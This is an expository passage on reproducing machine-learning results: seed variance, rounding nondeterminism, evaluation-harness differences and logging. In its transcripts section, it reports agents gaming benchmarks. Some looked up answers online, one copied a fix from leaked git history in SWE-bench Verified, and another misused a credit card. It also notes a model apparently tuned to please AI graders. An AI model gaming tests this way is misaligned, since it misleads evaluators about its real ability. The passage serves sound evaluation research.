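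The developer could avoid most of this work by proving only a sample of its answers. It would first commit to its answers to all 10,000 questions, and the tester would then pick 100 at random for proof, which would take about 25 hours. If the developer had falsified 5% of the answers, the chance that all 100 were genuine would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If it had falsified only 0.5%, it would escape detection about 60% of the time, but could have raised the score by at most half a point.

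With a full proof, readers don't have to trust the developer, the tester or a chip manufacturer about the calculation, though they do rely on the cryptography and the software that implements it. The proof doesn't show that the test labels are correct, that the developer hadn't already trained on similar questions, or that customers get the same model. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting customers check the last point by asking for a proof that a particular answer came from the committed weights. They could then find out if the company had tested one version and sold another.

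## Random variation and when a rerun counts as a match

A zero-knowledge proof can establish that particular weights achieved a particular score, but not how well another model trained the same way would do. Two training runs with the same code and data usually produce slightly different models, so even a faithful rerun rarely reproduces the published score exactly. To judge whether a rerun matches, a checker needs to know how much the scores of two runs can differ by chance.

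### Where the variation comes from

Training begins with random weights, and a different start leads to a different model. The program also shuffles the training data, usually before every epoch, so each run processes the examples in a different order. Augmentation and dropout add further random choices during training. Authors who divide the data themselves often do so at random, which changes the examples the model is trained and tested on. If they search for hyperparameters at random, another search may pick different settings. Seeds control all of these choices, but not rounding in the arithmetic, which can change with the GPU, the software library and the batch size.

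Random variation was recognized early as a problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) used one algorithm to teach a simulated robot to run. They repeated the training ten times, changing only the random seed, then split the results into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed so much that a reader could have mistaken them for the results of two different algorithms. At the time, many papers in the field averaged five runs or fewer.

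*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) compared sources of variation on five tasks. The random choice of training and test data generally caused the most variance, and the initial weights caused less than half as much. Reruns with new seeds on the original split therefore show whether others can get the score on that split, but they understate how much the score would vary with different training and test data.

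*Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) is the largest study so far of how much the random seed affects results. Its 186 experiments covered image classification and time series forecasting, and each used 100 seeds with the hardware, software, data split and hyperparameters fixed. ResNet20 averaged 91.19% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image dataset after 200 epochs, with a gap of 1.18 percentage points between the best and worst runs. After ten epochs, the gap was 11.04 points.

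Forecasting models differed much more from one another. After ten epochs on ETTh1, the electricity transformer dataset, the errors of the simple model NLinear lay within 0.0008 of each other, around a mean of 0.392. Those of Autoformer, a Transformer model, spread over 0.269 around a mean of 0.511, so no single tolerance would suit both models. Autoformer's spread was larger than it would be in a normal paper because Coakley and Gundersen turned off early stopping for this comparison. Autoformer did best after one epoch, when its spread was 0.088.

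In forecasting, too, more runs did unusually badly for their set than unusually well (266 against 34, across 94 sets of 100 runs). A single bad rerun is therefore weak evidence against a forecasting paper.

Different laboratories will usually see more variation than this, since they also use different hardware and software. Coakley and Gundersen cite Pham, Wang and colleagues, who found that random choices such as initial weights and data order could change an image model's accuracy by up to 10.8%. With those choices fixed, differences in software and hardware could still change overall accuracy by up to 2.9%, and accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%.

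### From a rounding error to a different answer

Computers round nearly every result to the nearest number they can store. Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that can store only 1, 1.0078, 1.0156 and so on above 1, in steps of 1/128. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders:

- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1: the small numbers make about 0.0043. The total of 1.0043 is more than halfway to the next step, so it rounds up to 1.0078.
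- (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027: the sum 1.0016 rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

With FP32, a 32-bit format with much smaller steps, both orders give the same result here, but FP32 only makes such differences smaller and rarer. In an example from *RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025), (0.5 + 1,000,000,000) − 1,000,000,000 gives 0 because FP32 numbers near a billion are 64 apart, while 0.5 + (1,000,000,000 − 1,000,000,000) gives 0.5.

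A neural network often adds up thousands of products to compute a single value. A GPU splits such a sum among many small processors that work at the same time, then combines their partial sums. GPU models and libraries split the sum differently, so they round in different places. In some operations, each processor adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order of addition then depends on timing, which affects the rounding, so the same machine can give different results on two runs.

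Results can differ for reasons besides the order of addition. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that some programs calculate a × b + c in one step and round once, while others round after multiplying and again after adding. Apple's GPUs also treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero, which other processors don't do by default.

Such a small difference can change a language model's answer. The model scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Greedy decoding, the simplest procedure, always picks the most probable token, so one would expect the same answer every time. Yuan and colleagues show a case where two runs of the same model on the same question produced the same text up to one point. There, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it continued with "know". The second gave "have" 46.65%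 and "know" 46.64%, so it continued with "have". From then on, each run was continuing a different text.

A single rounding step is enough to explain this. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score, and BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Moving one score by one step therefore multiplies the ratio of two probabilities by e^0.125, or 1.133. The ratio of 49.75 to 43.91 is also 1.133. In the other run, the two scores were practically tied.

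Rounding differences during training change the weights, and the changed weights affect every later update. Coakley and Gundersen cite an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one weight by the smallest possible amount led to substantial differences in the trained models' performance.

### How much hardware and batch size matter

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark scores. They ran four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in twelve settings, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 questions. The weights and questions stayed the same, and they used greedy decoding. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy over the twelve settings, in percentage points:

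| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The top two models reason at length before they answer, which gives their outputs many more chances to diverge. The figures for AIME'24, a mathematics competition, are also large because it has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, more than 90% of the first model's BF16 answers diverged at some point between settings, yet the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about 1 point. Presumably, most of the changed answers were still right or still wrong, and many of the other changes cancelled out.

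Users of a hosted model usually don't know the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. The batch size affects how the GPU splits its sums, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. In a September 2025 post in *Connectionism*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He and others at the company identified the server's changing load as the main reason hosted models give varying answers. Many people had blamed the unpredictable timing of processors within a GPU, although most of the operations a language model uses to produce text give identical results when repeated with identical input.

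According to a summary on OpenAI's forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He et al.) reports that running one prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding produced 80 different completions. Rewriting the operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition made all 1,000 completions identical.

### Making a run repeatable, and what it costs

Setting a seed takes no computing time and makes the random choices the same in every run on the same system, as long as the authors set it in every library they use. The choices may still differ on another system. Donaghy and colleagues point out that one seed leads to different random numbers on an ordinary processor, on Nvidia's GPUs and on Apple's. The order of the training data can also change with the number of GPUs.

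The next step is to replace operations that add numbers in a timing-dependent order with deterministic ones, which always add in the same order on a given machine. *Towards Training Reproducible Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2022) combines this with record and replay. During the original run, a tool intercepts the random bytes that the operating system supplies to the program and saves them to a file, and in a rerun it feeds the same bytes back. Researchers therefore don't need to find every place in the code that needs a seed. The file takes up only 13 to 38 kilobytes.

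Chen and colleagues tested the method on six public image models and a commercial forecasting model from Huawei, and every rerun gave exactly the same predictions as its original. But training took longer. The average time rose from 1.75 to 2.18 hours for ResNet-56 and from 7.1 to 15.0 hours for a larger network, WRN-28-10. The deterministic operations caused the delay, while recording and replaying added no significant time.

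For language models, the equivalent is the batch-invariant kernel. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on a GPU, and a batch-invariant one splits its sums in the same way for every batch size. It is slower because ordinary kernels gain speed by adapting to the batch. In one of Thinking Machines' tests, the time rose 62%, from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average increase of 34% for SGLang, a program for running language models. The two figures come from different tests, and LMSYS's average would be 39% if it included the slowest of the three versions tested. In the same post, ordinary SGLang gave up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, while the deterministic mode always gave one.

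Newer methods try to make repeatable generation faster. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text with fast kernels, then verifies the output only for requests that need a repeatable answer. This suits a chatbot service where few requests need one. When every request does, as in a benchmark run, LLM-42 was slower than batch-invariant kernels in the tests in *CoRun* (2026). *CoRun* instead pads the batches so that the GPU always works on the same shape.

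Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 to anyone who reports a single run with greedy decoding, although it roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation, which takes 34% less memory than full FP32. Neither guarantees identical answers. On MATH500, 2.2% of the first model's answers still diverged between settings with FP32, and up to 3.4% with LayerCast. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a correction with lower overhead, which adds less than 4% to the response time for small batches but only narrows the gap between number formats.

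Getting identical results on different hardware is harder still. RepDL, a free library by Xie and colleagues at Microsoft Research, fixes the order of additions in every sum and rounds the results of basic operations such as logarithms the same way on every processor. It supports only FP32, whereas most large models use 16-bit or smaller formats. Xie and colleagues call the slowdown mild but give no measurements.

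Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, so that every step gives identical results on Nvidia GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors. On their six machines with eight GPUs each, they measured training at about a fifth of the speed of an optimised standard program. Partly for this reason, they trained Open-1B on a tenth as much text as was used for the comparable Olmo 2 1B, and it does worse than that model on benchmarks.

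Outsiders can check Open-1B's training much more strictly than Pythia's. With Pythia's checkpoints, a sceptic can repeat a stretch of training and see whether the result comes close to the published one. With Open-1B, the repeated result should match the published one bit for bit, so even a few hidden training examples would cause a mismatch. A home computer can check one step, but the whole run has roughly 85,000, so many people would have to share the work.

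### Why a repeatable result may not be typical

Suppose a method averages 82.6% over all possible seeds, but seed 42 gives 84.0%. If the published code uses that seed and deterministic operations, everyone who reruns it on the same system will get 84.0%. A hundred such reruns are still one observation of the method, because they all repeat the same random choices.

Coakley and Gundersen describe a case where random variation affected a comparison between two systems for finding names in text, which had published scores of 90.94% and 91.21%. When Reimers and Gurevych reran both with many seeds, the system with the lower published score turned out to be generally better, even though each published score may have been perfectly repeatable.

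Some Huawei developers told Chen and colleagues that they disliked fixed seeds because they feared getting worse models. That fear seems mistaken if they choose the seed in advance, since an unseeded run also uses a set of random numbers, and there is no reason to expect that set to be better. Their objection was stronger for software testing, where varied runs expose more faults. Record and replay suits them because it keeps the original run random and still lets them repeat it.

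Making training exactly repeatable also takes computing time that could be used for other experiments. In the computing time used to train Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues could have trained about five ordinary models with different seeds. Those models would have shown how much the result depends on the seed, which one exactly repeatable model cannot do, but they would not have let outsiders detect hidden training data with the same certainty. For a paper that claims a better training method, training with five seeds is usually more useful.

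### Does 84.0 match an average of 82.6?

Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of 84.0% from a single run. A checker trains the model five times with new seeds and gets an average of 82.6 with a standard deviation of 0.8. A reasonable rule is to ask whether 84.0 could be one more run of the same kind. If scores follow a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for one further run is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n).

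Here s is the standard deviation and n is the number of reruns. The 1 under the square root accounts for the variation of the further run, and 1/n accounts for the uncertainty in the average of the reruns. The factor t comes from a statistical table and is needed because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. For five runs t is 2.78, so the interval is 82.6 ± 2.78 × 0.8 × √1.2, or 82.6 ± 2.4. The published 84.0 falls within this interval, which runs from 80.2 to 85.0.

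The 95% confidence interval for the mean is too narrow for judging a single rerun, though people often use it that way. Here it is 82.6 ± 2.78 × 0.8/√5, or 82.6 ± 1.0, which would wrongly reject 84.0. The interval shows where the average of very many runs probably lies, and single runs can fall well outside it.

If the paper's 84.0 is an average of ten runs, the 1 under the square root becomes 1/10. Assuming the original runs varied as much as the checker's, the interval shrinks to 82.6 ± 1.2, and 84.0 falls outside it. Whether a rerun matches a published number can therefore depend on how many runs that number averages.

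A match means little if the checker made very few reruns. With the same average and standard deviation, the interval would be:

| Reruns | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | 82.6 ± 12.4 |
| 3 | 82.6 ± 4.0 |
| 5 | 82.6 ± 2.4 |
| 10 | 82.6 ± 1.9 |
| 20 | 82.6 ± 1.7 |

With only two reruns, the interval used to judge a match is so wide that almost any published score would count as one. Doing more than ten reruns hardly narrows the interval, because the score of a single further run will always vary.

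Results are often only roughly normally distributed. Coakley and Gundersen tested 122 of their sets of 100 runs for normality, and 71 deviated significantly. Only 39 deviated strongly, 37 of them in forecasting. A checker can use the range of the reruns without assuming a particular distribution. If the published run comes from the same distribution as n reruns, the chance that it falls outside their range is at most 2/(n + 1). With five reruns, that limit is one in three, so falling outside the range is weak evidence of a problem. Lowering it to 5% takes 39 reruns, which few people can afford for a large model.

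The reruns should also vary any conditions that may have differed in the original run. Five seeds on one machine don't show how much the score depends on the GPU, so their interval may be too narrow for judging a score from another laboratory. When someone rescores a language model, the score may vary only with settings such as the GPU. The same formula gives about ±21 points on AIME'24 and ±2.4 on MATH500 when applied to Yuan and colleagues' twelve BF16 settings for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A rerun could therefore almost never contradict a published AIME'24 score from one such run.

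Even a good match may not support the paper's claim. If the paper reported 84.0 as an improvement on a baseline score of 83.0, the published score would fit the reruns, but the reruns' average would be lower than the baseline score. The checker would then have to rerun the baseline too.

### The best of ten seeds

The published 84.0 could also reflect selective reporting, if the authors ran ten seeds and reported only the best. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the true mean is 82.6 and the true standard deviation is 0.8, the expected best of ten runs is 82.6 + 1.54 × 0.8, or about 83.8, which is close to the published figure.

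Under the same assumption, a single run would reach 84.0 about 4% of the time, and the best of ten runs about 34% of the time. This is evidence that the reported score was selected from several runs, but not proof. The mean and standard deviation come from only five reruns, and if the true mean were 83.0, a score of 84.0 would be unremarkable for a single run. How likely selection is also depends heavily on how common it is in the field to report the best seed.

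More reruns would estimate the mean more precisely, but they couldn't show how many runs the authors had made. Rerunning the authors' seed wouldn't show this either, since it should give 84.0 whether they chose that seed before or after seeing the scores. Only a complete file of the authors' results for each seed could settle the question. If it contains ten scores centred on 82.6 with 84.0 at the top, the authors reported their best run.

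## Prompts, test setups and logs in language model evaluation

Even a complete list of a language model's scores by seed is hard to interpret without knowing how testers posed the questions. Unlike an image classifier, which can only return one of its labels, a language model returns text, so testers have to decide how to word each question, how much the model may write and which answers to accept. The software that implements these decisions is called the evaluation harness. Changing it can move a score much more than changing the seed, even with the same weights and questions.

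### Three ways to mark the same exam

In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA model scored much lower there on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to the program used to run the test. Researchers were using three such programs for MMLU: the original from the benchmark's creators at UC Berkeley, Stanford's HELM, and the Harness from the non-profit lab EleutherAI.

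One of the questions is about how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation, and the correct option is A. All three programs showed the model five solved examples first, and their prompts were almost the same. The Harness left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices" before the four options. The programs differed more in how they scored the answer:

- The original program compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and ignored all other tokens.
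- HELM let the model produce its most probable token, whatever it was, and checked whether it was "A".
- The Harness compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each made up of the letter and the text after it.

Suppose the model gives an irrelevant word a probability of 30%, A 24%, D 12%, and B and C 10% each. The original program picks A and marks the model right. HELM gets the irrelevant word and marks it wrong. For the Harness, suppose also that each word of an answer is one token with a probability of 0.3, given the words before it. If the text of A has 12 words and the text of D has 8, their probabilities are 0.24 × 0.3¹² and 0.12 × 0.3⁸. D is about 62 times as probable as A, mainly because it is shorter, so the Harness marks the model wrong. Some testers correct for length by dividing the logarithm of each probability by the number of tokens, which would put A first again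 in this example.

Hugging Face ran all three programs on eight models. These are six of them:

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

Falcon 40B beat LLaMA 65B on the Harness and lost to it on the other two. Strong models also scored lower on the Harness, while the weakest scored higher there than on the other two, where their scores were close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. Perhaps the weak models had not learned to connect a letter with an option but could still tell which text was more plausible.

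The original program and HELM never differed by more than 2.4 points, so letting the models choose tokens other than the four letters hardly mattered. The five examples had probably taught the models to answer with a letter. The large gaps must come from scoring complete answers or from the Harness's slightly different prompt, but the comparison can't separate their effects because both changed at once.

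The Harness's developers later changed its method to match the original program. A score reported as "from the Harness" could have been computed with either method unless the tester gave the version.

### Attempts, temperature and token limits

Developers can also choose a prompt that suits their model. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticises developers for reporting MMLU scores with non-standard prompts, and gives Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra as an example. Google compared the model's score of 90.0% with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. But GPT-4 had given one answer after five examples, whereas Gemini Ultra had reasoned through each question 32 times and given the most common answer if enough of the attempts agreed. Google's technical report also compares the models under the same conditions. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% to GPT-4's 86.4%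 when each gave one answer after five examples, and 90.0% to GPT-4's 87.3% when each made 32 attempts.

Extra attempts help even more when a single success is enough. If a model solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. Papers usually call the 30% figure pass@1 and the 94% figure pass@8. Pass@8 is useful in programming, where automatic tests can pick out an attempt that works, but less so in mathematics, where someone with eight different answers usually can't tell which one is right.

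The sampling temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one. The program divides each token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. If one token's score is 2 higher than another's, it is e² (about 7.4) times as probable at a temperature of 1 and e⁴ (about 55) times as probable at 0.5. A temperature that works well for one model may cause another to repeat itself, so using the same value for every model isn't necessarily fair.

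A token limit can cut off an answer before it reaches the result, so a problem the model would have solved is marked wrong. Suppose a model gets 80% of problems right without a limit, and the limit cuts off 15% of its answers. If these are a random selection, the score drops to 0.85 × 80% = 68%. The drop is smaller if the model would have gotten most of them wrong anyway.

The harness then has to find the answer in the text. Many mathematics benchmarks tell the model to put its result in a box, and a simple scoring script gives no credit for a correct result anywhere else. Readers who have the model's full output can distinguish this failure to follow instructions, which matters in some uses, from an error in mathematics.

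### Reasoning gains on thirty questions

These settings matter a lot in research on reasoning, where a paper may claim a gain of a few points on a small test. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-evaluated published models under a common protocol. They found the results highly sensitive to the seed, sampling settings, prompt format, hardware and software. Models trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, improved only modestly on their starting models and far less than their developers had claimed. They also showed signs of overfitting, especially to AIME'24, the mathematics competition with 30 problems. Models trained to imitate worked solutions generalized better to tests their developers had not focused on.

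With only 30 problems, luck has a large effect on the score. Suppose a model always solves ten of them, never solves another ten, and has a 50% chance on each of the rest. Its average score is 50%, and the standard deviation between runs is √(10 × 0.25)/30, or 5.3 points. A five-point gain between two runs is therefore weak evidence of improvement. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation to 1.7 points.

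However, more runs can't make up for the small number of problems. If the organisers had drawn 30 other problems of the same kind, the model might have solved more of them. In this example, the choice of problems adds a standard deviation of about 7.5 points to any estimate of the model's general ability. Part of this error cancels out when testers compare two models on the same problems, but not all of it, because a method may happen to suit these 30.

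Developers still rely on tests as small as AIME 2025, which has 30 problems. For *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected the technical reports of 117 models from 2025 and early 2026, and 61 of the models had a score on AIME 2025. Their index counts two models as different if their scores differ by more than 2% of the range between the best and worst model. By this rule, 89% of the pairs on AIME 2025 differ. But 2% of the range is at most 2 points, and one problem is worth 3.3 points, so two models can count as different because one solved a single extra problem.

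A common protocol makes comparisons easier, but it can disadvantage a model trained for another setup. OpenAI raised this objection about ARC-AGI-3.

### One model, 100% and 70.3%

ARC-AGI-3 consists of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, and 100% means that it completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it did so with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark.

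The dispute over these setups began with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its researchers examined the model's attempts and found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also started dropping the oldest moves.

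OpenAI changed both settings: it kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old material instead of discarding it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. The new version also measured its limit in tokens instead of characters, but this made little difference because the record consists mostly of grids with one token per character.

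ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any provider's special settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI argued that its settings match how it trains its models and runs them in its products. Both arguments are reasonable, but they concern different questions. Someone choosing a product wants to know how well a model works with the software its developer built for it, while a researcher may want to know how models compare when each has to select for itself what to write down and remember.

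When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on games that are not public, for each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
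| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction, also cost less at every effort level. The effort setting hardly mattered with the adapter, but with the standard harness it changed the score by up to 45 points, and low effort scored worse than none. A tester who reported only "GPT-6 Astra, standard harness" would still omit the effort setting.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, ARC Prize published both results on launch day. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% without naming the setup in the same sentence. A reader comparing that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% would see a 92-point gain in less than two months. With the standard harness for both models, the gain was 55 points, which is still very large.

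Mixing setups can also change how models rank. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. Argon scored 97.5% with a provider adapter. If a table listed the adapter scores of Astra and Argon next to Fable's standard score, Fable would drop from first place to last. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with labels, which prevents this as long as people copy the labels with the numbers.

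Different agent software can raise a score even further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what happens in the game and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness, up from 13.33% with the official one. Part of the gain comes from extra attempts. If a game's score was below 80, Zeng and colleagues ran it again with more reasoning effort and kept the better result. They disclose this rule, but the official runs did not use it. Anyone designing a harness can also study the public games, so a test on the other games would be stronger evidence.

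### What transcripts reveal

OpenAI's researchers had to look at what the model saw and did at each step to find the deleted reasoning, because they could not have found it from a score of 7.8%. A transcript of an agent run records the prompts, the model's replies, its tool calls and their results. It can show that the harness caused a failure or that a success was undeserved.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) collected 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They used language models to search the transcripts for suspicious behaviour. Some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, which would be scored as a success if they found the answer. Others had used the wrong credit card when booking flights, which would be scored the same as a harmless mistake. The team published all the transcripts, about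 2.5 billion tokens, so others can look for behaviour that it missed.

Agents found another shortcut in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which they fix real bugs in public software. Each task gives the agent a copy of the project from before the bug was fixed, but some copies still contained the project's later history, according to a September 2025 report on the benchmark's GitHub page. Transcripts showed agents listing this history, where they could read the developers' own fix. The final tests check only whether the repaired program works, so a copied fix would pass. Removing the later history prevents this in new runs. To check old runs, someone has to search the transcripts for the commands that display it.

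Transcripts also help explain genuine successes. ARC Prize's recordings show that GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for each game's state and wrote plans in it. In another harness, which let it run code, it wrote programs such as a maze solver and added to them as new obstacles appeared. ARC Prize treats the results from that harness as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

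Even a full transcript may lack the model's reasoning. The Provider Adapter passes GPT-6 Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next in a form that ARC Prize can't read. Outsiders can therefore check every move behind the 99.9%, but not why the model made it. The notes that the model carries forward are at least visible with the standard harness.

A single transcript is also weak evidence if the researchers chose it from many. Mossel argues that claims about scientific discoveries by language models should come with the full log of prompts and replies, including the failed attempts. Otherwise readers can't tell how much of the idea came from the people writing the prompts. Some chat services carry summaries from one conversation to the next, so a hint from an earlier conversation may influence the final one without appearing in its log.

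### Language models as judges

Many tasks have no single correct answer that a simple program could look for, so testers often have another language model judge the output. The judge's errors then affect the score. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. A model that is right on 60% of questions scores 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 10 = 61%, and one that is right on 90% scores 86.5%. The first score is almost correct only because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel out, and the gap between the models shrinks from 30 points to 25.5.

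The error is worse if the judge treats the models differently. If the weaker model writes so persuasively that the judge accepts 25% of its wrong answers, its score rises to 67%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when it isn't what the user wanted. This is an impression from using the model, not a measurement, but a judge would score such a model too highly.

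Zheng, Chiang and colleagues measured several such biases in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Model judges tended to favour longer answers and often favoured whichever answer came first. When the researchers swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. But it agreed with human judges in more than 80% of cases where both had a clear preference, about as often as people agreed with each other. Newer judges are probably more consistent, and a tester can easily check a judge by presenting each pair in both orders and marking a sample by hand.

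Readers can repeat such checks only if they have the judge. SAI's audit of ICML 2026 papers, reported by 虎嗅网, found that one paper's released code lacked the judge used for one of its tables. Others could run the rest of the code but would have to choose a judge and write its prompt themselves. If their results differed, they couldn't tell whether the model or the new judge was responsible. The authors could have avoided this by releasing the judge's name, version and prompt, along with its verdict on every answer.

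### A minimum record for a score

A language model score needs a record detailed enough for someone else to run the same test and to see where a different result came from:

| Part of the test | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version or hash of the weights, provider, date of the run, number format |
| Questions | Version of the dataset, and the number of each item used |
| Prompt | Full text as sent, including hidden instructions and the worked examples in order |
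| Generation | Temperature, seed, reasoning effort, token limit |
| Attempts | How many, and the rule for combining or choosing them |
| Agent software | Version, tools, internet access, how it stores or drops old material, limits on steps and cost |
| Scoring | Code that extracts the answer, the judge's version and prompt, the way of averaging |
| Output | Every reply, tool call and verdict, including crashes and runs that hit a limit |

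Most of this record takes no extra experiments, because the harness already has the information during the run. Hugging Face's comparison of the three MMLU programs lists the exact version of each in three lines. The output is the largest part, and if it has to stay private because the test questions are secret, the testers can still publish the rest.

Several free harnesses save much of this record. Stanford's HELM published the raw prompts and predictions behind its MMLU scores. EleutherAI's Harness can write the prompt and output for each question to a file. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, was designed with agents in mind and keeps an evaluation's settings, messages, tool calls and scores in one log. Hugging Face, which archived the Open LLM Leaderboard after testing more than 11,000 models, now offers its own harness, lighteval, and helps others set up leaderboards. The harnesses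 use different log formats, so anyone comparing logs usually has to convert them first.

To recompute a published score, readers need the evaluation harness and any program the publisher used to process its output. *MMLU reproducibility issue* (ykoreeda, 2023) describes running the version of the Harness that the Open LLM Leaderboard specified, with the command it gave. The output had no overall MMLU score, and averaging the subject scores didn't give the number on the leaderboard. Hugging Face's staff explained that they processed the results further with their own program.

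## Results that can be rerun and still mislead

A reader who has the harness, the settings and every other file may reproduce the published score exactly. The score is then correct, but the paper's claim may still be wrong. Papers usually claim that a method beats the alternatives or that a model has some ability, and an exact rerun repeats any unfair comparison or faulty data behind the claim.

### Drummond's objection to exact reruns

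*Replicability is not Reproducibility* (Drummond, 2009) argues against the growing view that machine learning researchers should submit all their files with a paper. Drummond reasoned that a second experiment supports a claim more strongly the more it differs from the first, so an exact rerun is the weakest test.

The paper's main example is the speed of light. In 1671 Rømer noticed that the timing of eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on where the Earth was in its orbit. He proposed that light takes time to cross the extra distance, but many astronomers preferred explanations involving Jupiter's orbit and its other moons. Timing the same eclipses again would not have settled the matter, because the rival explanations were meant to fit those timings too. Bradley convinced most scientists in 1729 with a different kind of evidence, small changes in the apparent positions of stars.

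In an online discussion of the paper, Drummond argued that running the same program on the same data again adds no support for, for example, the claim that unlabeled examples can improve a classifier, whereas trying other algorithms and datasets does. Drummond also thought that collecting everybody's files would take a lot of work from authors and reviewers and do little more than catch fraud, which seemed too rare to justify the effort.

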